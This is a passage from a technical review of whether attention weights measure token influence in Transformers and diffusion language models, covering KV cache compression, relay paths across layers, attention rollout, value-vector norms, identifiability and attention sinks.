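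In *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026) deleted many different sets of entries from the cache of LLaMA3.1-8B and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the full and the reduced cache. The attention score of the deleted entries had a rank correlation of 0.45 with this divergence, where 1 means that both rank the sets in the same order and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.53 for the change in the heads' outputs, which takes the value vectors into account, and 0.77 for the paper's own method, which estimates how that change affects the final prediction. Attention therefore partly predicts the effect of deletion but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

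The consequences depend on how much the system deletes. The table gives the scores of the same model on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and related tasks in long texts, at a length of 16,000 tokens:

| Share of entries deleted | Chosen by attention (SnapKV) | Chosen by change in head output (CAOTE) | Chosen by estimated change in prediction (Hwang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
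| 10% | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| 50% | 64.1 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| 75% | 45.8 | 56.1 | 66.3 |
| 90% | 28.8 | 40.6 | 52.5 |

Deleting the tenth of the entries with the least attention lowered the score by only one point, as expected if their total weight was small. The gap between the methods widened when they had to delete more important entries. Part of this gap may instead come from SnapKV deleting the same share of entries in every layer, which the method of Hwang and colleagues does not do. Hwang and colleagues also found that their method performed worse when its estimate left out the final normalisation, which supports the point that a change in a head's output is not enough to predict a change in the answer.

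An average can hide a severe failure on one task. Zhang and colleagues tested several tasks in which a model has to find an item planted in a text of 128,000 tokens, keeping only 5% of the cache. With Qwen2.5-7B, SnapKV still scored 100 on two of the tasks, but on a third it scored 16.4, compared with 99.6 for the full cache. DropKV, which ranks tokens by the deletion formula above and so includes their value vectors, scored 81.6 on that task. Each method ran with its own default settings where possible, so the value vectors may not explain the whole difference. *CriticalKV* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its selection method, which also uses the value vectors, reduced the average change in output in 92% of the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and 86% of those of Mistral-7B.

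Attention also changes as the model generates text, because each new position has its own query. *LazyEviction* (2025) observed that during long chains of reasoning some tokens receive a lot of attention, then little, then a lot again, so a system may delete them just before the model uses them again. Go and Park ranked heads by how strongly they focused on a single earlier position. The ranking at the end of the prompt correlated at only 0.58 with the ranking over the whole answer, while the ranking at the first generated token correlated at 0.77. A weight that is negligible for one query may therefore be large for a later one, even though the token at $j$ and its key have not changed.

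Deleting cache entries can damage reasoning abruptly. *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026) found that accuracy fell from 22% with 70% of the cache kept to zero with 50% kept, although deletion by attention still did better than random deletion across the budgets tested. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that when a prompt contains several instructions, deletion can remove more of some than of others, and that the damage depends on the deletion rule and the model.

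Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) question in *Random Attention* whether attention scores help at all in this setting. Their method keeps the entire prompt and deletes other cache entries at random. With about a quarter of the usual cache, Qwen3-4B solved 87.4% of 500 mathematics problems this way, compared to 93.9% with the full cache. SnapKV reached 70.3% under its normal rules and 82.9% when it also kept the prompt. Random deletion reached only 45.9% without protecting the prompt, which may be why random deletion did badly in earlier comparisons.

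A token's weight can still be related to its contribution despite this result. Wang and colleagues attribute the result mainly to repetition, because a model restates the intermediate results it is still using, so losing one copy rarely matters. To test information that was not repeated, they stated a passcode once and asked for it after the system had reduced the cache 57 times. Random deletion never preserved the passcode. The model reproduced it in 0.4% of cases with SnapKV and in 84% with a method that combines attention with a preference for keys unlike the others. The passcode evidently received too little attention for SnapKV to keep it, although the answer depended on it entirely.

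In another experiment, they kept a planted fact in only some of the model's eight groups of heads, each of which stores its own keys and values. The model retrieved the fact in at most 3% of cases when only one group kept it, 60% when a particular pair did, and 99% when all eight did. So the effect of losing a token in one head depends heavily on which other heads can still access it.

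## How influence passes between positions across layers and heads

Azangulov and colleagues limit the attention that position $i$ gives to a set of blanks, but another position can still take in information from those blanks and pass it on to $i$.

### A relay through a third position

A simple example is a network with three positions, $j$, $k$ and $i$, and two layers of one head each. The vector at each position is a single number, the value vector is the same number, and each layer adds the head's output to the number already there. The network has no normalisation or feedforward part. In layer 1, $k$ attends only to $j$, while $j$ and $i$ attend only to themselves. In layer 2, $i$ attends only to $k$, while $j$ and $k$ attend only to themselves.

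| Position | At the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $j$ | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| $k$ | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| $i$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Layer 1 copies the 5 from $j$ to $k$, and layer 2 copies it from $k$ to $i$. If $j$ starts with 7 instead, $i$ ends with 7. Yet the attention weight from $i$ to $j$ is exactly zero in both layers, so the pair would count as conditionally independent under any threshold $\delta$.

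### When fixed zeros rule out influence

When zeros come from a mask, a graph can show which tokens cannot affect a given prediction. The graph has a node for every position at every level of the network (the input, the output of layer 1, and so on up to the last layer). An edge runs from position $a$ at one level to position $b$ at the next if at least one head in the layer between them allows $b$ to attend to $a$. Every position also has an edge to itself at the next level, because the residual connection carries its vector forward regardless of attention. The token at $j$ can affect the prediction at $i$ only if a path leads from $j$ at the input to $i$ at the last layer.

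The final vector at $i$ depends only on vectors one level below, at positions with an edge to $i$. Those vectors depend only on positions with an edge to them, and so on down to the input. Normalisation and the feedforward network treat each position separately, so they add no edges. A masked position contributes nothing to the softmax denominator, so its key cannot alter the other weights. If $j$ is not among the input positions reached this way, changing the token at $j$ cannot alter the prediction at $i$, provided that the mask does not depend on the tokens.

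The same check works as a matrix product. Let $M_\ell$ have a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if layer $\ell$ has an edge from $j$ to $i$, and a 0 otherwise, with 1s along the diagonal for the residual connections. In a network with $L$ layers, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of

$$M_L \cdots M_2\, M_1$$

counts the paths from $j$ to $i$, and a zero means that there are none. A positive count makes influence possible but does not guarantee it, since the contributions along two paths may cancel.

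In a left-to-right model, the causal mask lets each position pass information only to itself and later positions, so later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, even indirectly.

A sliding-window mask lets each position attend only to itself and a limited number of positions before it, which saves computation on long texts. If the window covers the 100 preceding positions, information can travel up to 100 positions per layer. Information from position 1 therefore cannot reach position 350 in a three-layer network, but it can in a four-layer one. In both networks, the attention weight from position 350 to position 1 is fixed at zero in every head of every layer. Models with sliding windows use text from outside the window by passing information through intermediate positions.

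Developers often pack several unrelated documents into one training sequence, with a mask that lets each position attend only within its own document. The matrix $M_\ell$ is then block diagonal, with one block per document. A product of these matrices has the same block structure, so no path joins two documents, however deep the network is. The mask has to apply in every head and layer, because a single unmasked head would open a path between documents.

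Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) used graphs of this kind in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* to study how attention blends the vectors at different positions. They considered networks made only of attention layers, with suitable limits on the learned matrices. They proved that if at least one token can reach every position, directly or through others, all the vectors converge exponentially to a common vector. Their bound on the speed of convergence is lower for masks that require more steps, such as sliding windows. Real Transformers also have residual connections and feedforward networks, and the paper constructs cases in which normalisation prevents the convergence. Still, the result shows that repeated attention can mix tokens thoroughly even when most pairs of positions never attend to each other.

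### When the zeros are computed

Without a mask, softmax gives every position some weight, so the graph contains every possible edge and the path condition cannot rule out influence between any two positions. An analyst could keep only the edges whose weight exceeds some threshold, but the resulting graph would describe a single input, because attention weights vary with the input.

A graph of the large attention weights can miss a dependence between tokens, as the relay shows. Suppose that in layer 2 position $i$ can attend to itself, with a score of 0, or to $k$, with a score of $10(x_k - 6)$, where $x_k$ is the number at $k$ after layer 1. When $j$ starts at 5, $x_k$ is 5, the score is −10 and the weight on $k$ is about 0.00005. The graph then contains no path from $j$ to $i$, and $i$ ends close to 0. When $j$ starts at 7, the score is 10, nearly all the weight goes to $k$, and $i$ ends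 close to 7. The token at $j$ changes where $i$ attends even though the weight from $i$ to $j$ is zero in both runs, so checking that this weight stays at zero after the sampler fills $j$ would not reveal the problem.

Small weights can also add up over many routes. Suppose that a text has 1,000 positions, that $i$ spreads its attention evenly over them, and that in the layer before, every position other than $j$ gave $j$ a weight of 0.1. The direct weight from $i$ to $j$ is 0.001. The total over all two-step routes through other positions is about

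$$\sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_{ik}\,\alpha_{kj} \approx 999 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 \approx 0.1,$$

a hundred times as much.

A stricter condition would require every position outside the set $U$ of newly filled blanks, not only $i$, to give $U$ negligible attention. That would leave no strong first step for a relay, at least for the current input. But few sets of blanks would meet this condition. Nguyen-Tri, Ranjan and Shen (2025) observed in *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* that nearby blanks in LLaDA attend strongly to each other, while distant blanks have little effect on the token the model is about to reveal.

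### What the caching studies measured

Azangulov and colleagues cite two caching studies as evidence that the vectors at visible tokens are stable. Both studies aimed to make diffusion models faster, and each measured something narrower than the argument requires.

Hu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Diffusion Language Model Inference via Efficient KV Caching and Guided Diffusion*, divided the sequence into the prompt and the answer. In Dream, they compared the attention scores between prompt positions at each of 256 steps with the same scores at the start. The correlation stayed between 0.9 and 1.0, higher than for scores that involved the answer. Because the comparison spans the whole of generation, it is good evidence that prompt tokens change little in how they attend to one another. However, the scores are products of queries and keys, so they don't measure changes in the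 value vectors that a relay would pass on. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every score would leave it at 1 but make the attention weights much more uneven.

*dKV-Cache* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tracked queries, keys and values while LLaDA generated 128 tokens in 128 steps. Once the sampler had revealed a token, the vectors at its position became relatively stable, but those at still-masked positions "continue to fluctuate significantly". A position's keys and values changed most at the step that revealed its token. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers stored the vectors from just before that change and reused them widely, but it stayed nearly intact when they waited one more step before storing them.

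Caching can change a model's predictions even when its accuracy stays nearly the same. With stored vectors refreshed every eight steps, LLaDA's score rose from 77.6% to 78.9% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 39.6% to 46.3% on the programming tasks of HumanEval, but fell from 30.8% to 28.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions. If the stored vectors had been identical to freshly computed ones, the predictions would have been the same. Caching systems refresh their stored vectors because small differences accumulate, and Nguyen-Tri and colleagues built a system that refreshes them when attention to the most-attended tokens shifts.

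PUNT also changes more of the text at once than an ordinary generation step does. Ma and colleagues filled one position per step on average, whereas PUNT's first test tentatively fills about half of the remaining blanks. Adding 500 tokens may change the vectors considerably even if adding one hardly changes them.

Block-wise diffusion models finish one block of tokens before starting the next, and finished blocks cannot attend to the current one. The path condition therefore guarantees, without any measurement, that the stored keys and values of finished blocks stay exactly the same while the model fills the current block. This guarantee does not cover the current block, where all positions can attend to one another.

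### Blanks as relays

Even if the visible tokens were perfectly stable, other blanks could still relay influence. Caching studies agree fairly well on which blanks change most. Xi, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *LoSA* that only a small share of positions changed substantially between two steps of a block-wise model, mainly those around newly revealed tokens. In *d²Cache*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2025) tracked the keys at one blank while LLaDA solved a mathematics problem in 256 steps. The keys changed gradually until about step 64, then rapidly until the sampler filled the blank at about step 98, and little after that. In 90% of cases, the next token LLaDA filled in was within 10 positions of the last one.

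So the blanks most likely to relay a change are those next to newly filled positions and those the model is about to fill. *dLLM-Cache* (2025) is consistent with this. It recomputes the prompt's vectors only at long intervals, but repeatedly checks which answer tokens' value vectors have changed most.

Nguyen-Tri and colleagues found that the changes are larger in later layers of LLaDA, and *CAI-DLLM* (2026) reports the same pattern across 1,319 GSM8K problems. Stable vectors in early layers are therefore weak evidence that vectors in later layers are stable.

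A change in the vectors at blanks does not prove that other positions use them. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) tested whether they do by training diffusion models with a mask that leaves no path between any two blanks. Each blank can attend only to itself and to visible tokens, and visible tokens can attend only to one another, so that they cannot relay information between blanks. On Sudoku, accuracy fell from 80.2% in the standard model to 68.1%, and on Zebra logic puzzles from 96.9% to 71.5%. The masked models processed about half as many tokens, because they can leave out blanks that they are not about to fill.

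He and colleagues conclude that blanks hold intermediate results for one another. In Sudoku, a model can work out which digits are possible in one empty cell and use them to narrow down the next. They also trained a model that let them control how many other blanks the one being filled could access, and its Sudoku accuracy rose with that number. These were small models trained on puzzles, in which nearly every cell constrains others. For ordinary text, they cite a comparison in which a similar restriction worsened perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is, from 36.5 to 48.9. The restricted model also had a different mask for visible tokens, which may account for part of the difference.

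As in the capital example, the tokens can still be dependent. The digits in two empty cells constrain each other, even though the mask keeps either cell from affecting the prediction at the other.

### Averages over heads and the last layer

A condition on every head and layer has to be checked in each one, because an average can hide one strong head, as in the earlier example of DAPD's scores. The problem grows with the size of the network. If the average weight from $i$ to $j$ over $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers is $m$, a single weight can be as large as $HLm$, up to the maximum of 1. In a network with 32 layers of 32 heads, the average must be below about 0.00001 to guarantee that no weight exceeds 0.01.

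The last layer's weights alone can also mislead, because they don't show what information moved in earlier layers. In the example with three positions, suppose that $i$ copies the number from $j$ in layer 1 and attends only to itself in layer 2. The weight from $i$ to $j$ in the last layer is zero, but $i$ already has the number, and the residual connection carries it to the output. In the original relay, the last layer has a large weight on $k$ and none on $j$, although the information $i$ receives from $k$ came from $j$.

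Azangulov and colleagues nevertheless used the last layer to support their argument. For each token that PUNT had accepted, they added up the attention to tokens accepted before it in the same step and plotted the total against the KL divergence. They did this for all heads of the last layer but for no other layer. The plot can show how attention in that layer relates to changes in predictions, but not whether attention was negligible throughout the network. DAPD's average over the last 30% of layers likewise omits the earlier layers.

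### Attention rollout and attention flow

The mixing of information also changes what an attention weight refers to. In the first layer, a weight on position $k$ is a weight on the token at $k$, but by the fifth layer the vector at $k$ may contain information from dozens of tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) illustrated this with a small six-layer model without a causal mask, trained to predict whether the next verb in phrases such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. In the paper's examples, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform, so they gave little indication of which words mattered.

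They proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. The first, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths. For each layer, it takes the attention matrix $W_\ell$, usually averaged over heads, and combines it in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual connection:

$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

It then multiplies the matrices of all layers. For the relay, with rows and columns in the order $j$, $k$, $i$, this gives

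$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row belongs to position $i$. Its first entry is the weight from $i$ to $k$ in layer 2 ($\tfrac12$) times the weight from $k$ to $j$ in layer 1 ($\tfrac12$). Rollout thus assigns a quarter of the final content of $i$ to $j$, even though $i$ and $j$ do not attend to each other directly in either layer. Rollout's proportions are exactly right in this example, since the final number at $i$ is $x_j + x_k + 2x_i$, where the $x$ are the starting numbers.

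The second method, attention flow, treats the weights in $A_\ell$ as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow between $i$ at the top and $j$ at the bottom. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity. In the relay, both pipes between $i$ and $j$ have a capacity of $\tfrac12$, so the flow is $\tfrac12$, as it is for $k$ and for $i$ itself. Flow separates the inputs less sharply than rollout here, and Abnar and Zuidema saw the same tendency in their examples. The computation it requires also grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies the computation by 16.

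Rollout and flow both matched an experimental measure of word importance much more closely than raw attention did. The researchers measured importance by replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. For the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

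Rollout can be used to check the path condition, because an entry is zero exactly when no path of positive weights joins the two positions. If a mask produces all the zeros that block such paths, a rollout of zero rules out influence. When the weights are computed from the input, a small rollout value does not rule out influence, because rollout holds the weights fixed at their values for the current input. In the version of the relay where the token at $j$ determines whether $i$ attends to $k$, rollout gives about 0.00001 when the token at $j$ is 5, but changing that token to 7 moves the value at $i$ from about 0 to about 7.

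Averaging over heads can have a similar effect. Suppose each layer of the original relay has eight heads. One makes the copy, and the other seven attend from each position to itself and contribute nothing to the output. The network adds the heads' contributions, so $i$ still ends at 5. But the average weight for each step falls to one eighth, and rollout falls from 0.25 to about 0.004.

Rollout and flow also leave out the value vectors, the matrix applied to each head's output, normalisation and the feedforward networks. Neither method uses negative numbers, so neither can represent cancellation. If one intermediate position holds the number from $j$ and another holds its negative, the two cancel when $i$ attends equally to both, but rollout adds the two routes together. The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also an assumption. If the residual vector is ten times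 as long as the attention output, the attention output makes up far less than half of the result. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) replaced the fixed split with a measurement based on vector lengths and compared the two in 32 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, models that predict masked words.

Later researchers have used rollout more cautiously. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention alone would spread information, not of how the vectors evolve. In left-to-right models, the causal mask biases rollout towards early tokens because more positions can access them, and Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and compared it with a method that manipulates attention and observes the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a set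 of questions about short texts, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the other method. Some of this gap may be due to the setting, since the adaptation ignored the model's output probabilities and rollout showed artefacts on images that may have come from the causal mask. *AtMan* left out attention flow because it takes too much computation for large language models.

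The best evidence that blanks don't act as relays comes from Jiang and colleagues, who applied rollout to LLaDA. About halfway through the answer to a mathematics problem, rollout was concentrated on a few prompt tokens and revealed tokens, with a negligible amount on blanks. This was one example at one step, and rollout can miss a route that depends on a single head. The training experiments by He and colleagues are more direct because they removed the routes and measured the loss of accuracy, but they used puzzles rather than ordinary prose. Blanks may well relay little in most sentences and a great deal where many unknown tokens constrain one another, which is also where filling several blanks at once is most likely to produce errors.

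## Why a large attention weight can carry little influence

To derive independence stability, Azangulov and colleagues need the claim that a prediction stays unchanged only if attention is negligible. The claim does not hold in general, because position $i$ can give $j$ a large weight even when replacing the token at $j$ does not change the prediction at $i$. This can happen in several ways, some of which have been observed in trained models.

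### Value vectors close to zero

A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a token with a large weight can contribute little if its value vector is small. Suppose each value vector is a single number. Position $i$ gives a weight of 0.9 to a comma with a value of 0.01 and a weight of 0.1 to a noun with a value of 2. The output is 0.209, of which the comma contributes only 0.009. Replacing the comma with a semicolon that has the same key and a value of −0.01 lowers the output by 0.018.

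Deleting the comma has a much larger effect. The noun's weight rises to 1 and the output to 2, because the comma's weight now goes to the noun. A token with a large weight and a tiny value therefore contributes almost no content but still reduces what other tokens contribute. Its influence depends on whether one deletes it, replaces it with a similar token, or replaces it with one that has a different key.

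Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced a way to take the value vectors into account. They rewrote a head's contribution to position $i$ as

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector at $j$ after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. Instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone, they measured the length of the whole vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, an approach known as norm-based analysis.

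They applied it to BERT on 992 text samples from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token that ends each passage, and that changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. This is because the separator's vector $f(x_j)$ tended to be short where its weight was large (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and only −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also had shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones, while its weights showed almost no relation to word frequency.

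The correction is small for most tokens. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, far less than attention weights can vary. The correction matters most for the few tokens that receive the most attention.

Later, the 2021 study of BERT and RoBERTa added the residual connection and normalisation to this measurement, and several of the cache-compression methods described above extended it beyond a single head to a layer's output or the final prediction.

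### Contributions that cancel

The length of a contribution does not show whether another contribution cancels it. Suppose that position $i$ gives a weight of 0.4 to itself and 0.3 to each of two blanks, A and B. Position $i$ has a value of 1, and each blank has a value of 0. The sampler fills A with a token of value 2 and B with a token of value −2, and the weights stay the same. The two tokens then contribute 0.6 and −0.6, which cancel.

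| Blanks filled | Output at $i$ |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.4 |
| Only A | 1.0 |
| Only B | −0.2 |

Filling both blanks leaves the output unchanged, although the attention from $i$ to the pair adds up to 0.6. Filling only A changes it. So the example refutes independence stability itself as well as the argument for it, and PUNT would make an error here if it tested $i$ against the pair and later dropped B. (Evidence in real texts can also cancel, which is a question about probabilities and not about the network.)

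Cancellation between tokens requires a coincidence, because another token at A would probably have a different value, but cancellation between heads can hold for every token. If two heads each give $j$ a weight of 0.8 and copy its value $x$, but the output matrix reverses the sign of one copy, their contributions are $0.8x$ and $-0.8x$, which add up to zero whatever $x$ is. An analyst can detect this by adding the heads' vectors for $j$ and then measuring the length of the sum. This would miss the cancellation between A and B, since neither token's own total is zero.

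### Contributions that later layers discard

A contribution can also reach position $i$ intact without affecting the prediction. Suppose the vector at $i$ has two entries, and a head with an attention weight of $0.9$ adds $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ to the second. If the later layers and the final scores depend only on the first entry, the prediction stays the same.

Sometimes the later layers discard a contribution only for certain inputs. Suppose that the feedforward network passes on $\max(0, x - 10)$, where $x$ is 2 before attention. A contribution of 4.5 raises $x$ to 6.5, but the result is 0 with or without it. Two such contributions raise $x$ to 11, and the result is 1. Each token alone therefore appears to have no influence, but a test of the pair would detect the change. This does not contradict independence stability, by which independence from a set implies independence from its parts,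 but not the reverse.

### Different weights with the same output

A head's output does not generally determine its attention weights. If three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, then weights of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) all give an output of 2, so the middle token's weight could be anything from 0 to 1.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this ambiguity arises in any head once the text is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Let $A$ be the matrix of attention weights and $T$ the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_j)$, so that the output is $AT$. With $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$, at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ are linearly independent:

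$$\operatorname{rank}(T) \le \min(n, d_v)$$

If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, the weights of a position can therefore change in at least $n - d_v$ independent directions without changing the output. These directions form the left null space of $T$. The new weights must also sum to 1, which removes at most one direction and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$. They must also be nonnegative, but softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them positive. In the example, the one remaining direction is (1, −2, 1). In BERT, where $d_v$ is 64, a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions.

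The result allows the weights to vary, but not necessarily by much. When one token has nearly all the weight, the others are so close to zero that the weights may be able to change very little. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the head must be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys, which may rule out some alternatives.

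The "only if" claim fails in this case too. Suppose that filling the middle position with a token of value 2 changes the weights from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0). The output stays at 2 even though the new token receives all the attention.

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention to remove the ambiguity. It subtracts the part of the weights that lies in the left null space. All three sets of weights in the example then become about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which still gives an output of 2. In BERT, effective attention was identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differed more as texts grew longer. The large weights on the separator in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' later finding that the separator contributes little.

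Effective weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposed a version that keeps the sum at 1 and would give ⅓ to each token in the example. Brunner and colleagues had considered a similar version but thought its interpretation was unclear.

Both versions of the effective weight hold the value vectors fixed and find weights that would produce the same output, so neither measures influence. When the actual weights are (0, 1, 0), changing the first token's value from 1 to 4 leaves the output at 2, yet that token has an effective weight of 0.14 in one version and ⅓ in the other. A sampler depends on the effect of changing a value vector, and that effect depends on the actual weight.

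### Why attention sinks form

Large attention weights that carry little content most often fall on attention sinks, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes as a small set of uninformative tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention. In left-to-right models, the sink is usually the first token. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in a model with 15 billion parameters.

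Softmax encourages sinks because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant. If 100 tokens all have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to the position's vector. If one token instead has a score of 10 and a value vector close to zero, it gets 99.6% of the weight and the head adds almost nothing. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

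Ran-Milo proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) that some tasks require an attention sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero at every other position. To do this with near-zero error, a single-layer softmax model must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token, which has no content of its own, at every position without the trigger.

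The proof is by contradiction. If a fixed share of the weight went to ordinary tokens at positions where the output must be zero, the model would have to shrink those tokens' value vectors almost to zero, and it could not then recover their average at the trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some position. If the weights do not have to sum to 1, a model can solve the task without a sink, and the models Ran-Milo trained with such weights did so.

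Large models contain heads that behave this way. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

### What sinks do

Researchers disagree about whether sinks do more than switch heads off. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one view that the sink is an empty position for heads that require no information from other tokens, and another that the model stores information there for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, cites evidence that sinks encode global information. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another view, that attention to the first token keeps the vectors at different positions from blending too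 much over many layers.

The causal mask limits where the storage view can apply. In a left-to-right model, the first position can attend only to itself, so its vectors cannot contain information about the rest of the text. If every text opens with the same marker, the value vector there is always the same, however much weight it receives. Only sinks at later positions, or in models without a causal mask, can store information about other tokens.

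Sinks also seem compatible with good performance. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), replacing many small heads with fewer, larger ones of the same total size strengthened sinks and improved the model's predictions.

If sinks exist because heads cannot switch off, giving heads a switch should remove them. Qiu and colleagues added a gate, a set of learned factors between 0 and 1 that multiply each head's output and depend on the vector at the position that receives it. They compared several versions:

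| Design | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% |
| Gate on the value vectors instead | 29.7% |
| Gate on the output, with the same factors for every input | 36.4% |
| Gate on the output, with factors of at least 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink almost disappeared only when the gate could bring a head's output close to zero for some positions and not for others. This supports the explanation that sinks substitute for a way to turn off a head's output.

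However, gating does not make attention weights a reliable measure of influence. The gate multiplies a token's contribution by a factor that averaged 0.116 in the most effective version. At that factor, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 5 contributes about 0.46 instead of 4, so gating is another reason a large weight can have a small effect.

### Sinks in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models also have sinks, but theirs often move. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) covers LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, which handles images as well as text. In LLaDA, about 37% of the sinks were on blanks and another 37% on whitespace. Dream's sinks often started at the rightmost blank and moved left as the model filled in the text, while MMaDA's mostly stayed in place.

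They then prevented each head from attending to its largest sinks, which they identified from the step before. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved:

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 82 | 79 | 75 |
| LLaDA-8B | 76 | 75 | 55 |
| MMaDA-8B | 54 | 53 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (left-to-right) | 85 | 2 | 1 |

Blocking a sink forces its weight onto other tokens, as deleting the comma does in the first example, so Llama's collapse does not prove that its sink contains information. Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models are less affected because each position has access to the whole text, and because the sampler can delay filling a blank when the model becomes less confident about it.

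In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the value vectors of 10,000 sinks and 10,000 other tokens in each of two models. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. The sinks' value vectors are not negligible. At a weight of 0.9, a typical LLaDA sink would contribute a vector of length 2.1, while an ordinary token with a weight of 0.1 would contribute one of length 0.8. The sink's contribution may still carry little information if it is nearly the same for every text, but we can't tell from its length whether it is.

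A training experiment gives better evidence that a sink can work without carrying content. Zhang and colleagues added a token that attends only to itself and that every other token can attend to. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, from 35.2% to 48.9%. Accuracy was still 48.8% when the token's value vector was fixed at zero. Gates were less dependable, raising the HellaSwag score at 0.5 billion parameters but lowering it from 59.5% to 52.9% at 1.5 billion. The researchers attribute the drop to adding new parameters to a model converted from a left-to-right one.

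Sinks on blanks are a particular problem for arguments about samplers. PUNT tests blanks against large groups, which may well include a sink. In some heads, the attention from $i$ to the group is then large even if no token in the group affects the prediction at $i$. In DAPD, a blank that acts as a sink could score highly with many other blanks. This would add unnecessary edges to the graph and might lead the sampler to fill that blank early for reasons unrelated to dependence.

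### Equal weights on relevant and irrelevant tokens

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained models whose attention weights do not distinguish tokens that matter from tokens that don't. The training data consisted of groups of three tokens. One token gives the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two give the values of its effects. Each effect matches the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group's vocabulary. The three tokens appear in random order, so the model sometimes has to infer the cause from its effects. The two effects are conditionally independent given the cause.

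The 45 models were left-to-right Transformers with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. In each model, only one of the two attention layers was useful, and its weights depended on the tokens' positions, not on which tokens they were. After this layer, the vector at the second token was approximately the average of the vectors that the two tokens produce on their own, each multiplied by 0.54 to 0.57. The information about the cause was in the vectors. Two effects with the same value moved the average towards that value, and two with opposite values cancelled out.

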